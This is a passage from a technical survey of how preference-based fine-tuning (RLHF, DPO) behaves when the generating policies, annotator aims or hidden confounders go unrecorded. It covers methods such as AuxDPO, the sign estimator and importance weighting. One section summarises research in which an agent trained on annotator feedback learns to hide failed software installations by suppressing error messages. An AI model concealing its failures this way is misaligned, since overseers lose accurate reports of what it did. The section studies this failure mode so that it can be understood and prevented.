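At $\rho = 1$, all three models have less than 55% accuracy on mismatched comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. The adversarial design helps most when the training data contain a few mismatched examples, but its advantage disappears at $\rho = 1$. A developer who tested only on matched comparisons would miss the problem, because accuracy on those rises slightly as $\rho$ increases.

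Every model in this experiment was given the user's aim. Comparing only users with the same aim therefore removes the confounding, but at $\rho = 1$ there is still a lack of overlap, because no helpfulness-focused user judged a prompt from the harmlessness half. The results thus show how hard the problem is when the confounder is recorded. If the aims were hidden, an analyst could not group users this way. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar suggest asking users to explain their choices, or inferring their aims from demographics and past conversations.

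### Measuring confounding by disagreement

If the confounder is missing and nothing can replace it, an analyst can still examine how much the answer varies among explanations that fit the data. *Delphic Offline Reinforcement Learning under Nonidentifiable Hidden Confounding* (Pace, Yèche et al., 2023) takes this approach. Its logs contain rewards instead of preference labels, but the problem is the same. A past policy's actions depended on an unrecorded context $z$, such as a patient's medical history, that also affected the outcomes.

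They define a *compatible world* as any combination of a hidden variable, a policy that reacts to it, and an environment that together reproduce the distribution of the logged trajectories. The two kinds of annotators in the driving example correspond to two such worlds. If $Q$ is the estimated value of an action under a new policy and $w$ is a compatible world, the uncertainty about $Q$ splits into three parts:

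$$\operatorname{Var}(Q) = \mathbb{E}_w\big[\text{chance}_w + \text{limited data}_w\big] + \operatorname{Var}_w\big(\mathbb{E}[Q \mid w]\big).$$

The last term, called *delphic uncertainty*, measures how much the estimates differ between worlds. In the road example, if the analyst considers the two worlds equally likely, the estimates of 55% and 76% have a standard deviation of 10.5 points. More data from the same source would not reduce this uncertainty.

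Pace and colleagues train several neural networks with different structures and starting assumptions. Each network infers a hidden variable from a trajectory and uses it to predict the logged actions and returns. They estimate a new policy's value with each network and compute the variance of the estimates. Their learning algorithm subtracts a multiple of this variance from each action's value, so the resulting policy tends to avoid actions whose apparent benefit depends on which hidden variable is inferred.

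In a simulation of sepsis treatment, patients' diabetes status was hidden. The measured disagreement did not fall with more data, and it rose as the old policy's decisions depended more strongly on diabetes. It was highest for vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure), the only treatment whose effects were confounded by diabetes.

They also used records of more than 33,000 intensive-care stays, from which they removed variables that had influenced treatment. The table compares their method with conservative Q-learning, the standard offline method they built on, and with imitating the doctors. Higher scores are better. The confounding strength is the largest ratio by which the probability of a treatment differs between two values of the hidden variables. The corresponding ratio in the driving example would be 4.

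| Removed variables | Confounding strength | Conservative Q-learning | Imitation | Delphic method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 14 | About 200 | 59.3 | 59.6 | 62.2 |
| Age | 48.2 | 64.4 | 64.7 | 66.5 |
| Orthopaedic diagnosis | 3.4 | 65.8 | 64.6 | 65.9 |
| None | 1 | 68.2 | 65.4 | 67.6 |

The method helps when the removed variables mattered a lot and makes little difference otherwise. The researchers estimated these scores from past records and corrected them using the removed variables. They could not correct for factors that the hospital never recorded but doctors may have considered, such as a patient's social circumstances.

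Disagreement is also an imperfect measure of confounding. All compatible worlds fit the data equally well, so the data cannot determine how much weight to give each one. A small set of networks may also learn similar explanations and produce the same wrong answer. Low disagreement is therefore weaker evidence than a bound that covers every hidden variable up to a stated strength.

The method would also be difficult to adapt to preferences because a single comparison has only one label. Pace and colleagues assume that the context stays fixed throughout a trajectory, so a long series of actions gives many clues about it. To infer the context from preferences, an analyst would probably need many labels from the same annotator, or several comparisons known to share the same hidden conditions.

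### Worst cases and proxies

Later work has mostly used logs with recorded rewards. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026), a thesis that surveys this area, notes that most reinforcement learning research omits hidden confounders.

*Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2025) uses the worst world that fits the data instead of disagreement among a few worlds. In one example, the video game Pong, the demonstrator sees the whole screen, but the learner cannot see the opponent. The demonstrator hits the ball to the centre mainly when the opponent is stuck in a corner, so centre shots look better to the learner than they are.

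Their method, Causal DQN, uses the logged result only for the share of cases in which the demonstrator chose the action being valued. For the rest, it assumes the lowest possible reward and the worst next state. Suppose the demonstrator plays to the centre in 20% of the situations that look alike to the learner and wins 90% of those points. If a lost point counts as zero, the method values a centre shot at $0.2 \times 0.9 = 0.18$, not 0.9. It beat the standard algorithm on all twelve Atari games in which the researchers hid part of the screen from the learner. Its drawback is extreme caution about actions the demonstrator rarely took, even if they were rare for reasons unrelated to the hidden information.

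*Confounding Robust Continuous Control via Automatic Reward Shaping* (2026) extends the approach to tasks with continuous actions, such as controlling a simulated robot. It uses the confounded log to shape the rewards of an agent that then learns by acting. This is a less demanding use of the data because the agent can find out what works by trying it, which a purely offline learner cannot do.

Venkatesh and Malikopoulos (2025), in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Under Confounding*, use *proxies*, recorded variables that carry information about the hidden one, instead of planning for the worst case. In the driving example, a log of the windscreen wipers could be a proxy for the weather. Proxies can identify the average reward without revealing the hidden variable in each case if, roughly, different mixtures of hidden conditions produce different patterns in the proxies. If drivers used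 their wipers equally often in all weather, the wiper log would carry no information about the weather.

### Annotators who see less than the policy

In the cases so far, the annotators knew something that the log omits. Annotators may also have less information than the policy had, and then they have to guess at what is missing.

*When Your AIs Deceive You* models this with an AI agent that installs software while the annotator reads its output. The agent installs a graphics driver and may then try to install CUDA, a toolkit for running calculations on graphics cards, with or without suppressing error messages. The total return is 1 if the agent stops after the driver, 11 if CUDA installs successfully, −4 if the installation fails and the output shows the error, and −5 if it fails and the agent hides the error. If the output does not mention CUDA, the annotator cannot tell whether the agent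 stopped early or hid a failure.

The model assumes that annotators judge an output by the average return of the histories that might have produced it. Annotators who consider both explanations of a silent output equally likely will value it at $(1-5)/2 = -2$. That is higher than the −4 for a reported failure, so they prefer the concealed failure 88% of the time. With the full history, they would prefer it only 27% of the time. If CUDA installs successfully half the time, the agent's strategies compare as follows:

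| Strategy | True average return | Average return in the annotators' eyes |
|---|---|---|
| Stop after the driver | 1.0 | −2.0 |
| Try CUDA and report errors | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Try CUDA and conceal errors | 3.0 | 4.5 |

Ordinary RLHF treats the annotators' view as the truth and trains the agent to conceal errors. Mild suspicion among annotators does not prevent this, because reporting errors would look better to them only if they believed that more than five in six silent outputs concealed a failure.

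Annotators who are too suspicious cause a different problem. Suppose CUDA installs successfully only 10% of the time and annotators think 90% of silent outputs conceal a failure. The agent should stop after installing the driver, but annotators now rate a silent output below an attempt with visible errors. RLHF therefore trains the agent to attempt an installation that will probably fail, because stopping would make annotators suspect a hidden failure. The paper proves that when observations follow deterministically from states and RLHF selects a policy that is not truly optimal, then compared with the best policy, annotators overestimate the agent more, the agent gives up real value to make them underestimate it less, or both.

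As with short clips, annotators' guesses depend on what they expect of the agent. Annotators who knew the exact policy and reasoned perfectly would be right on average, even without seeing the output. Telling the analyst the policy afterwards does not make the annotators' guesses more accurate, since they have already made them.

Suppose a company warns annotators that one agent often conceals errors. The annotators then assume that this agent concealed an error in 90% of its silent outputs, but that a second agent did so in only 10% of its own. They would prefer the same silent output to the same reported failure 40% of the time if they thought the first agent produced them, and 99% of the time if they thought the second did. An analyst who has both agents' complete histories, including every suppressed error, still needs to know which agent the annotators thought they were judging.

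An analyst who knows the annotators' beliefs can account for them when fitting the reward, but the labels may still leave the reward ambiguous. In the CUDA example, a successful installation looks the same to annotators whether or not the agent suppressed error messages. The labels therefore determine only the average value of these two kinds of success, weighted by how likely annotators think each one is. A reward that is far too high for success with suppressed errors, and correspondingly too low for ordinary success, fits the labels perfectly, but training on it can still lead the agent to conceal failures. In four small simulations where ordinary RLHF chose the wrong policy, modelling the annotators' beliefs led to the right one in three. The researchers attribute one of those three to luck, because the labels had left the reward ambiguous there too.

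Nobody can write down an annotator's beliefs about every possible history of a real computer system. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) therefore describes beliefs in terms of features, such as whether a robot hand has grasped a ball. In an early RLHF experiment, annotators sometimes approved of a hand that was merely between the ball and the camera. If the analyst knows they believed the hand had grasped the ball, their approval is correct evidence about the value of grasping.

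Lang and Forré prove that the ambiguity disappears if annotators' beliefs vary enough across what they see to cover every combination of features that can occur. The correlation problem can therefore return through the annotators' beliefs. If they always assume that a hand that grasps the ball has also left the table undamaged, their labels cannot separate the two, even if the log contains many cases where only one is true. Lang and Forré suggest using the internal representations of large AI models to approximate people's beliefs, but have not tested this.

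## Fitted rewards that change with the mix of policies

Even without hidden confounders, the mix of policies can change the fitted reward if the reward model is misspecified. This doesn't happen with a correct model, but if no reward in the family is right about every pair, the best fit tends to have smaller errors on common pairs than on rare ones.

### Common pairs decide which reward is closest

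Let $p_r$ be the preference probability implied by a reward $r$. Apart from a term that no choice of reward can change, the expected loss given earlier, with propensities $q$ and true probabilities $p^*$, equals

$$\sum_{(\tau,\tau')} q(\tau,\tau')\; D\big(p^* \,\|\, p_r\big), \qquad D(p\,\|\,p') = p\log\frac{p}{p'}+(1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-p'}.$$

$D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, derive this result for any set of comparisons. The fit is a projection of the true preferences onto the family. It is the member closest to them, and $q$ determines how much each pair contributes to the distance.

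DPO can have this problem even if all annotators share one reward. It represents a reward as $\beta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, and a language model has far fewer parameters than there are possible responses, so it can express only some rewards. *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) illustrates the consequences with three responses to one prompt, whose true rewards are 1, 2 and 0. The policy has a single parameter $\theta$ and gives the responses probabilities proportional to $e^{\theta}$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1. The reference policy has $\theta = 0$, so each response has probability one third. Up to a constant, the rewards this policy can express are $(a, -a, 0)$, where $a = \beta\theta$, so raising the reward of response 1 always lowers that of response 2.

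If nearly all comparisons are between responses 1 and 3, the fit has to match their true difference of 1, so $a$ is close to 1. Response 2, the best one, then gets the lowest reward. Other pairs give other answers:

| Pair that dominates the data | $a$ | Fitted rewards of responses 1, 2 and 3 | Average true reward after DPO, if $\beta = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 3 | 1 | 1, −1, 0 | 0.85 |
| 1 and 2 | −0.5 | −0.5, 0.5, 0 | 1.20 |
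| 2 and 3 | −2 | −2, 2, 0 | 1.75 |

The reference policy's average reward is 1, so training makes the policy worse in the first row. The true reward is the same in every row, there is no hidden variable, and the labels are unlimited. RLHF with an accurate reward model could not reduce the average reward, because it could leave the policy unchanged.

Pairs drawn at random from an ordinary policy mix can produce the bad case. Suppose the mix produces responses 1 and 3 equally often. If response 2 makes up a third of the data, $a$ is about −0.43 and response 2 ranks first. If it makes up less than about 12%, $a$ is positive and response 2 ranks last. Policies that seldom produce the best response can therefore generate data that train a new model to produce it even less often.

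Pair frequencies also matter for a correct model if training stops early. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Bai and colleagues, 2025) analyses a single DPO step for a model that can adjust each response separately. The step raises a response's probability if the response wins more often in the data than the current model predicts. The change is larger for responses that appear more often, so the rewards of rare responses take longer to reach their correct values.

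### AuxDPO

The remedy that Gopalan and colleagues propose, AuxDPO, adds an adjustable offset $\delta$ to the reward of each logged response. Unrestricted offsets could explain all the labels by themselves and leave the policy with nothing to learn. AuxDPO therefore requires that

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[\delta(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] = 0,$$

averaged over prompts, with the gradient taken at the reference policy. The gradient shows how changing the parameters would change the probability of each response. The condition prevents the offsets from containing any reward that the policy could gain through a small change in its parameters.

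In the three-response example, the gradients are 1, −1 and 0, so the condition forces the offsets of responses 1 and 2 to be equal. The true reward difference between those responses is −1 and the fitted difference is $2a$, so $a$ must be −0.5. Setting both offsets to 1.5 then gives total rewards of 1, 2 and 0. These match the true reward difference for every pair, so the frequencies no longer affect the fit. For large $\beta$, the resulting policy is also the one that RLHF would find with the true reward.

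The researchers trained three models on UltraFeedback and tested them on two other datasets by checking whether they gave the correct response a higher probability than an incorrect one. The table shows the percentage change in accuracy relative to each starting model:

| Model | DPO, RewardBench 2 | AuxDPO, RewardBench 2 | DPO, MMLU-Pro | AuxDPO, MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8B | +14.3 | +32.4 | +8.2 | +14.3 |
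| Llama 3.2, 1B | +14.1 | +43.3 | +6.3 | +12.5 |
| Qwen3, 0.6B | −8.2 | +18.4 | +11.3 | +22.2 |

When the 8B model wrote its own answers to MMLU-Pro questions, its accuracy was 25.4% before training, 27.1% after DPO and 39.3% after AuxDPO. IPO, a variant of DPO with a squared loss, did better than AuxDPO in one comparison, which tested the 1B model on MMLU-Pro.

AuxDPO also clearly beat DPO when the researchers trained only a small part of each model, where misspecification should be worse. But the language-model experiments did not change the pair frequencies while holding the true reward fixed, so they are better evidence that AuxDPO works than that it removes the effect of the policy mix. In the theory, the condition on the offsets averages over responses from the reference policy, but the implementation averages over the logged responses. Other models wrote the logged responses in UltraFeedback,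 so the policy mix could still affect the result through this condition.

### Disagreement makes win rates depend on the opponents

A more flexible model cannot remove misspecification caused by disagreement among annotators. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, prove that even if each annotator follows a Bradley-Terry model, no single Bradley-Terry model can in general represent the whole group. Siththaranjan and colleagues had earlier shown that when all pairs are equally common, the fitted model ranks responses by Borda count, their average win rate. Shirali and colleagues extend this result to unequal frequencies.

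Let $D(y)$ be the share of response $y$ in the data, and suppose both members of each pair are independent draws from $D$. At the best fit $\hat r$, the derivative of the expected loss is zero, which means that for every response $y$

$$\sum_{y'} D(y')\,\sigma\big(\hat r(y)-\hat r(y')\big) = \sum_{y'} D(y')\,P(y \succ y').$$

The right side is the Borda count of $y$ against opponents drawn from $D$. The left side is the win rate that the fitted rewards predict, and it rises with $\hat r(y)$. The fitted rewards therefore rank responses by Borda count. If all annotators share one reward, this ranking matches the ranking by that reward for every $D$, as *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) also shows. The ranking can change with $D$ if annotators disagree.

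Shirali and colleagues give an example with two equally common groups of annotators:

| | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for group A | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| Reward for group B | 3 | 9 | 4 |
| Average reward | 4.5 | 5 | 4 |

Response 2 beats response 1 in 50.2% of their comparisons, but response 1 beats response 3 57% of the time and response 2 beats it only 52% of the time. The more often response 3 appears in the data, the more the fitted reward favors response 1 over response 2. If responses 1 and 2 are equally common, the fitted reward ranks response 2 first when response 3 makes up 2% of the data, and response 1 first when it makes up 4%. Adding data from a policy that only writes response 3 can therefore change how the fitted reward ranks the other two.

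The researchers found the same sensitivity using a Pew Research Center survey that asked 5,101 people how likely they were to consider buying an electric vehicle. They estimated a reward for each answer among Republicans, Democrats and everyone else. "Not at all likely" had the highest average reward, but "not too likely" had the highest Borda count when all answers were equally likely to appear as opponents in comparisons. Shifting a fifth of the probability between opponents changed which answer had the highest Borda count.

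Pairing rules can have an even larger effect. *An Axiomatic Analysis of DPO and NLHF as Reference-Dependent Probabilistic Voting Rules* (Holliday, Lesnikowski and Maura-Rivero, 2026) restates a 1957 theorem that holds for any set of pair frequencies. Under this theorem, the fitted rewards reproduce each response's total number of wins, given the opponents it faced. A response can have a high win rate because it faced weak opponents, so its fitted reward need not follow its win rate.

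*Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) shows that when majority preferences form a cycle, the fitted ranking can depend on which pairs annotators compare. Suppose a third of annotators rank A above B above C, a third rank B above C above A, and a third rank C above A above B. Two thirds then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. If the dataset has equal numbers of each comparison, all three get the same fitted reward. But if nobody compares A with B, then B comes first, because it beats C and C beats A. Leaving out B against C instead puts C first, and leaving out A against C puts A first.

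Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, even when annotators disagree, the fitted ranking matches the ranking by average reward if annotators' deviations from the average are independent across responses and follow the same distribution for each one (under mild conditions on that distribution). The probability of a preference then depends only on the difference in average reward. Their proof assumes that all pairs are equally common, but the argument works for any $D$. In the example with three responses, the deviations don't follow the same distribution for each response, because the two groups agree about response 3 and disagree strongly about response 2.

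### The sign estimator

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, describe the same problem in terms of how much each annotator counts. They model each annotator's reward as a weighted sum of features and aim to estimate the average weights across annotators. If the feature differences between paired responses follow a normal distribution centred on zero, the standard fit instead gives an average in which each annotator counts in proportion to the mean of $p(1-p)$ over the pairs. Here $p$ is the annotator's probability of choosing the first response.

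People with strong preferences therefore count less. If one person would choose the first response in a pair 60% of the time and another would choose it 95% of the time, $p(1-p)$ is 0.24 for the first person and 0.0475 for the second, a ratio of about five. If the policies had produced responses that differed half as much, the second person's 95% would fall to 81%, and the ratio would fall to about 1.6. The policy mix therefore helps determine whose preferences the fitted reward represents.

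*Differential Voting* (An, Nakshbandi and Du, 2026) shows that other losses correspond to other voting rules, so changing the loss is one possible remedy. The sign estimator replaces the logistic loss with the share of labels that the reward predicts wrongly. It assumes that tastes are symmetric, meaning that annotators who depart from the average in one direction are matched by equally many who depart just as far in the opposite direction. On every pair, a majority then prefers the response with the higher average reward. The average reward function therefore predicts every majority correctly, so it minimises the loss however often each pair appears in the data.

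In the example with three responses, two equally common groups are automatically symmetric around their average, so with unlimited data the sign estimator would rank response 2 first for any $D$. But it would have to detect a majority of 50.2%, which would take more than 200,000 comparisons of that pair. It would still fail in the Pell Grant example, where tastes are not symmetric and the majority is on the wrong side of the average.

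The method also makes assumptions about sampling:

- The annotator and the pair are independent draws, which rules out confounding.
- The order of the two responses carries no information.
- Pairs with exactly equal average rewards have zero probability.
- To identify the feature weights up to scale, the data must include pairs with small differences in every combination of features.

The last condition is necessary because only close pairs show where the majority switches from one response to the other. A dataset that always compares a strong model with a weak one might not contain close pairs. The estimate also converges slowly, needing about eight times as much data to halve its error, compared with four times for an ordinary estimate.

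Aouad and colleagues tested the sign estimator on 200 simulated people. A language model played each person using a real person's survey answers, and judged pairs of responses from Anthropic's helpfulness data. The angle between the estimated feature weights and the true average was 63° with the standard fit and 41° with the sign estimator. The fitted reward disagreed with the average reward on about 12% of pairs with the standard fit and 8% with the sign estimator. The simulated tastes were not exactly symmetric, so the method can tolerate some departure from its main assumption. The sign estimator also beat a method that used annotators' identities to sort them into groups.

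### Near-duplicate responses

A policy that keeps writing almost the same answer increases that answer's share of the data. In the example with three responses, adding close copies of response 3 has the same effect as showing response 3 more often. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, prove that adding even one close copy can noticeably change the rewards produced by standard reward fitting, even if the preference rates for all pairs are exactly right.

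Procaccia and colleagues propose weighting each response by the share of the space of possible responses that is closer to it than to any other response in the data. The weighted likelihood multiplies each comparison's contribution by the weights of both responses. For example, suppose the possible responses form a unit square and the data contain three of its corners, (0,0), (1,0) and (1,1). Their weights are 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Adding a near-copy of (1,1) at (0.9,1) reduces the weight of (1,1) to 0.025 and gives the near-copy 0.395. Their combined weight is 0.42, only slightly above the original 0.375, so the other responses keep most of their weight. Procaccia and colleagues prove that the resulting rewards change very little if the copy is close enough and annotators' rewards vary smoothly across the space.

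They tested this with the prompt "Describe Paris". GPT-4o mini wrote the descriptions and simulated three types of annotators, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. They built one dataset with near-copies and one without. The standard fit gave romance the highest average reward in the original data, but art came first when the copies were included. With the weighted likelihood, the average reward for each topic changed little between the two datasets.

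The researchers designed this test to show that copies can cause harm, and it does not measure how often they do in practice. The theorem also assumes many comparisons of every pair, but a generated response usually appears in only one comparison.

The analyst calculates the weights from the responses, so they don't require a record of the policies. In effect, the weights replace the unknown policy mix with an even spread over a space that the analyst chooses. In the main Paris test, this space was a high-dimensional cube of numerical text summaries, and most points in it probably correspond to no real text. Other choices of space gave similar results, but the analyst still has to decide which differences between responses matter.

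### Which average the reward represents

When annotators disagree, a fitted reward summarises how each response fared against the particular responses it was compared with. An analyst who doesn't know the policy mix cannot tell what those other responses represent or how much each kind of annotator counted. Rewards fitted to two datasets with the same annotators and no labelling errors can rank the same responses in opposite orders, and neither order may match the ranking by average reward. Refitting the reward for a chosen mix would require the propensities.

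A richer reward model removes the error caused by limited capacity. In the example from Gopalan and colleagues, adding one suitable parameter would let the fitted rewards equal 1, 2 and 0 exactly, so the pair frequencies would no longer affect them. Current reward models are large language models, so this error may be small for common kinds of responses. Extra capacity does not help with disagreement if the model's only inputs are the prompt and the response.

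An analyst can at least check for disagreement using Siththaranjan and colleagues' method, which fits a range of rewards to each response. The method estimates how much of the variation in reward comes from the responses themselves rather than from hidden differences in how people judged them. In one version, this share was 89% for the helpfulness half of HH-RLHF and 77% for the harmlessness half, but only 53% for the two combined.

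Labels that identify the annotator can also let an analyst fit each group separately. In the example with two groups, this shows that response 1 is better than response 2 by 5 for group A and worse by 6 for group B. The average difference is −0.5 whatever the share of response 3. If the groups are unknown, several labels from each person can help to infer them. In *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024) replace the single averaged reward with one that depends on a hidden variable for each user. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026) argue in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* that when differences between annotators are unobserved, comparisons of two responses are not enough and annotators need to compare three.

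Shirali and colleagues show that even a little information about annotators helps. With two comparisons from the same person, an analyst can estimate how much people disagree about a pair and partly correct DPO for it. If every type of annotator labels every pair, a DPO-style loss can find the policy that is best for the average reward. However, this loss uses only the pairs on which all types agree, and they prove that no such loss can use the rest. They conclude that using all the data requires a separate reward model for each type.

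Separate models still depend on the Bradley-Terry assumption, especially when preferences are strong. Group A chooses response 1 over response 2 about 99.3% of the time, and group B chooses response 2 about 99.8% of the time. The conclusion that response 2 is better on average depends on the difference between those two rates. If 1% of labels were mistakes, the analyst could easily rank the two responses in the wrong order.

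## Estimating the missing policies and weighting by them

If a dataset does not record the generating policies, an analyst can try to infer them from the logged behaviour. Inferring which source produced each response lets the analyst restrict comparisons to pairs in which both responses came from the same model, or see which models were paired. Estimating how likely the sources were to produce each response lets the analyst reweight the labels and predict how a new policy would perform. Estimating these probabilities is much harder than identifying the sources, because knowing which model produced a response does not reveal how likely the model was to produce it.

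### Recognising which model wrote a text

Language models are easy to tell apart by their writing. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave five chat models the same prompts and collected 11,000 responses from each. They trained a text classifier on 10,000 responses per model, and it identified the source of the remaining responses 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. A reward model can exploit the same regularities when it uses the generator's identity as a shortcut.

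To find out what the classifier relied on, the researchers altered the responses and trained it again:

| Change to the responses | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Remove punctuation and formatting | 95.1% |
| Also shuffle the words | 88.9% |
| Shuffle the letters instead | 39.1% |
| Paraphrase with another model | 91.4% |
| Translate into Chinese | 91.8% |
| Summarise in one paragraph | 58.1% |

Word choice alone identifies the source model for most responses. But accuracy stays above 90% even when paraphrasing or translation replaces the words, so the models also differ in what they write about.

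The classifier needs labelled samples from every candidate model, and it always assigns each response to one of the models it was trained on. When Sun and colleagues left Grok out of the training data, the classifier attributed 82.8% of Grok's responses to ChatGPT. Closely related models are also harder to tell apart. Accuracy was 59.8% among four sizes of Qwen2.5, where guessing would give 25%. Successive checkpoints from one training run, which often supply preference data, would probably be even harder to tell apart.

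In *Who's Behind the Text?*, Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested the same classifier on newer models. They trained it on the oldest of four versions from each of five model families, then used it to identify the family behind other texts. They compared it with their own method, ATLAS, which adapts a language model separately to each family and checks which adapted model gives the text the highest probability.

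| Texts to identify | Classifier of Sun and colleagues | ATLAS |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar subjects and versions | 99.6% | 99.7% |
| New subjects | 95.0% | 98.0% |
| New versions | 72.0% | 84.3% |
| New subjects and new versions | 65.3% | 74.3% |

An analyst studying an old dataset therefore needs samples from the versions in use at the time, which their developers may have withdrawn.

### Settings leave fainter traces

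A model's sampling settings are much harder to recover than its identity. Sun and colleagues generated responses from one Llama model with four sampling methods and trained a classifier to tell them apart. Its accuracy on pairs of methods ranged from 50.0% to 59.6%, where guessing gives 50%. They also varied the temperature, which makes likely tokens even likelier when it is low. The classifier identified the correct temperature out of five 37.9% of the time, against 20% for guessing.

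Settings that a classifier cannot easily distinguish can imply very different propensities. Suppose each token in a 100-token response had a probability of 0.8 at temperature 1, with a single alternative at 0.2. At temperature 0.5, each token's probability rises to $0.8^2/(0.8^2+0.2^2) \approx 0.94$, which makes the whole response about 11 million times as likely.

The classifier received one response at a time and had no access to the model's probabilities. An analyst with the model's weights and thousands of responses known to share one temperature could estimate that temperature quite precisely by maximum likelihood. Estimating it is infeasible only for isolated responses or closed models.

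Conversations give partial evidence of an agent's system prompt (the developer's hidden instructions). In *Black-Box Forensics for Conversational LLM Agents*, White, Jafari and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) identified an agent's base model with 98% accuracy from a few turns of conversation. They also built a scorer that judges whether two conversations come from the same agent, without any training data from that agent. On unfamiliar system prompts, it scored a same-agent pair above a different-agent pair 77% of the time, rising to 94% when it combined 50 conversations per agent. Combining conversations requires knowing which ones came from the same agent, and a preference dataset without source labels lacks this information.

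### Recovering policies from control trajectories

There is less evidence for robot and simulator logs. Hu, Wang and Du (2025), in *Policy-Based Trajectory Clustering in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, sort trajectories into groups without labelled examples. One of their two methods starts with random groups and trains a policy to imitate each one. It then moves each trajectory to the group whose policy makes its actions most likely, and repeats the training and reassignment until no trajectory changes group.

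Scores for the resulting groups range from 0, when the groups carry no information about the true policies, to 1, when the groups match them exactly. On four simulated robots whose logs mix data from a partly trained policy and an expert, this method scored between 0.92 and 0.99. In a task where three policies steer a ball along different routes, it scored only 0.12. The policies chose different actions only near the start, so a single imitation policy could fit all three reasonably well.

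Trajectories cannot always be grouped by policy in a unique way. Hu and colleagues assume that each policy always takes the same action in the same state at the same time step, so two trajectories that differ in that action must come from different policies. But a third trajectory that never visits that state could belong with either, and no algorithm can decide without further assumptions.

Policies are much easier to identify from long records. *Generative Modeling of Individual Behavior at Scale* (Omi, Caccia and colleagues, 2025) identified players from 100 games each, with 94.4% accuracy among 47,864 chess players and 86.7% among 2,000 players of the car-football game Rocket League. At five minutes a game, the Rocket League result relies on more than eight hours of play per player, whereas a two-second segment of a person steering a robot provides far less evidence of who that person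 is.

With software agents, the fingerprint depends on both the model and its harness, the software that connects it to a browser. In *Known By Their Actions*, Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026) recorded the clicks, scrolling and timing of 14 models browsing the web. Their classifier reached F1 scores (which penalise both missed and false identifications) of up to 96% when all the models used the same harness, but did little better than chance when tested on a different one. Training on both harnesses brought the scores to between 74% and 81%. The classifier was also poor at detecting unfamiliar models. When the researchers left out of training the model it had identified best, it scored below chance at detecting that model as new on three of the four datasets.

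### Weighting labels to evaluate a new policy

An analyst who knows the policies' response probabilities as well as their names can estimate how often annotators would prefer a new policy $\pi$ to the old one without collecting new labels. *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) derives the formula for this estimate, assuming that both responses in every pair were drawn independently from a single reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$.

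Let $g(x,y,y')$ be the probability that annotators prefer response $y$ to $y'$ for prompt $x$, and let $L$ be 1 if they preferred the first response shown and 0 otherwise. Each response gets the weight

$$w(x,y)=\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)},$$

which is above 1 if the new policy produces the response more often than the old one did. Multiplying the label by the first response's weight and averaging over pairs for one prompt gives

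$$\sum_{y,y'}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y'\mid x)\,\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\,g(x,y,y')=\sum_{y,y'}\pi(y\mid x)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y'\mid x)\,g(x,y,y').$$

The right side is the probability that a response from the new policy beats one from the old policy. The same calculation works for the second response, with $1-L$ in place of $L$. Averaging the two, and then averaging over prompts, gives

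$$P(\pi\succ\pi_{\text{ref}})=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\big[w(X,Y)\,L+w(X,Y')\,(1-L)\big].$$

For each pair, only the winner's weight survives. The estimate is therefore half the average weight of the winning responses.

Take one prompt with two possible responses, A and B. The old policy gives each half the time, and A beats B 75% of the time. Two copies of the same response tie, so each wins half the time. Then A supplies 62.5% of the winners and B supplies 37.5%. A new policy that gives A 80% of the time has weights of 1.6 for A and 0.4 for B, so the formula gives

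$$\tfrac12\,(0.625\times1.6+0.375\times0.4)=0.575.$$

Running the new policy against the old one would give the same 57.5%.

### Long trajectories make the weights unstable

For a robot, the probability of a trajectory depends on the environment as well as the policy. With $\rho$ for the distribution of starting states and $P$ for the transition probabilities,

$$P(\tau\mid\pi)=\rho(s_0)\prod_t \pi(a_t\mid s_t)\,P(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t).$$

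Both policies face the same environment, so $\rho$ and $P$ cancel when the analyst divides one trajectory probability by the other:

$$w(\tau)=\prod_t\frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)}.$$

The analyst therefore doesn't need a model of the physics. But small differences between the policies multiply across steps. If the old policy turns left or right with equal probability and the new one turns left 60% of the time, each step multiplies a trajectory's weight by 1.2 or 0.8. The average weight stays at 1, but the average squared weight grows by a factor of 1.04 per step, reaching about 50 after 100 steps and 2,550 after 200. As a rough guide, 10,000 weighted trajectories carry as much information as 200 unweighted ones after 100 steps, and as 4 after 200 steps.

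Li, Ji and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, note that the error of this approach can grow exponentially with the length of the task, especially when the old policy is unknown. Instead of using weights, they fit a reward to human choices between individual steps, then work backwards from the last step to estimate how much reward the new policy would get from each state onward. This needs logged transitions but not the old policy's probabilities. The estimate still relies on the fitted reward and on data covering what the new policy does.

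### Estimating the old policy from its own output

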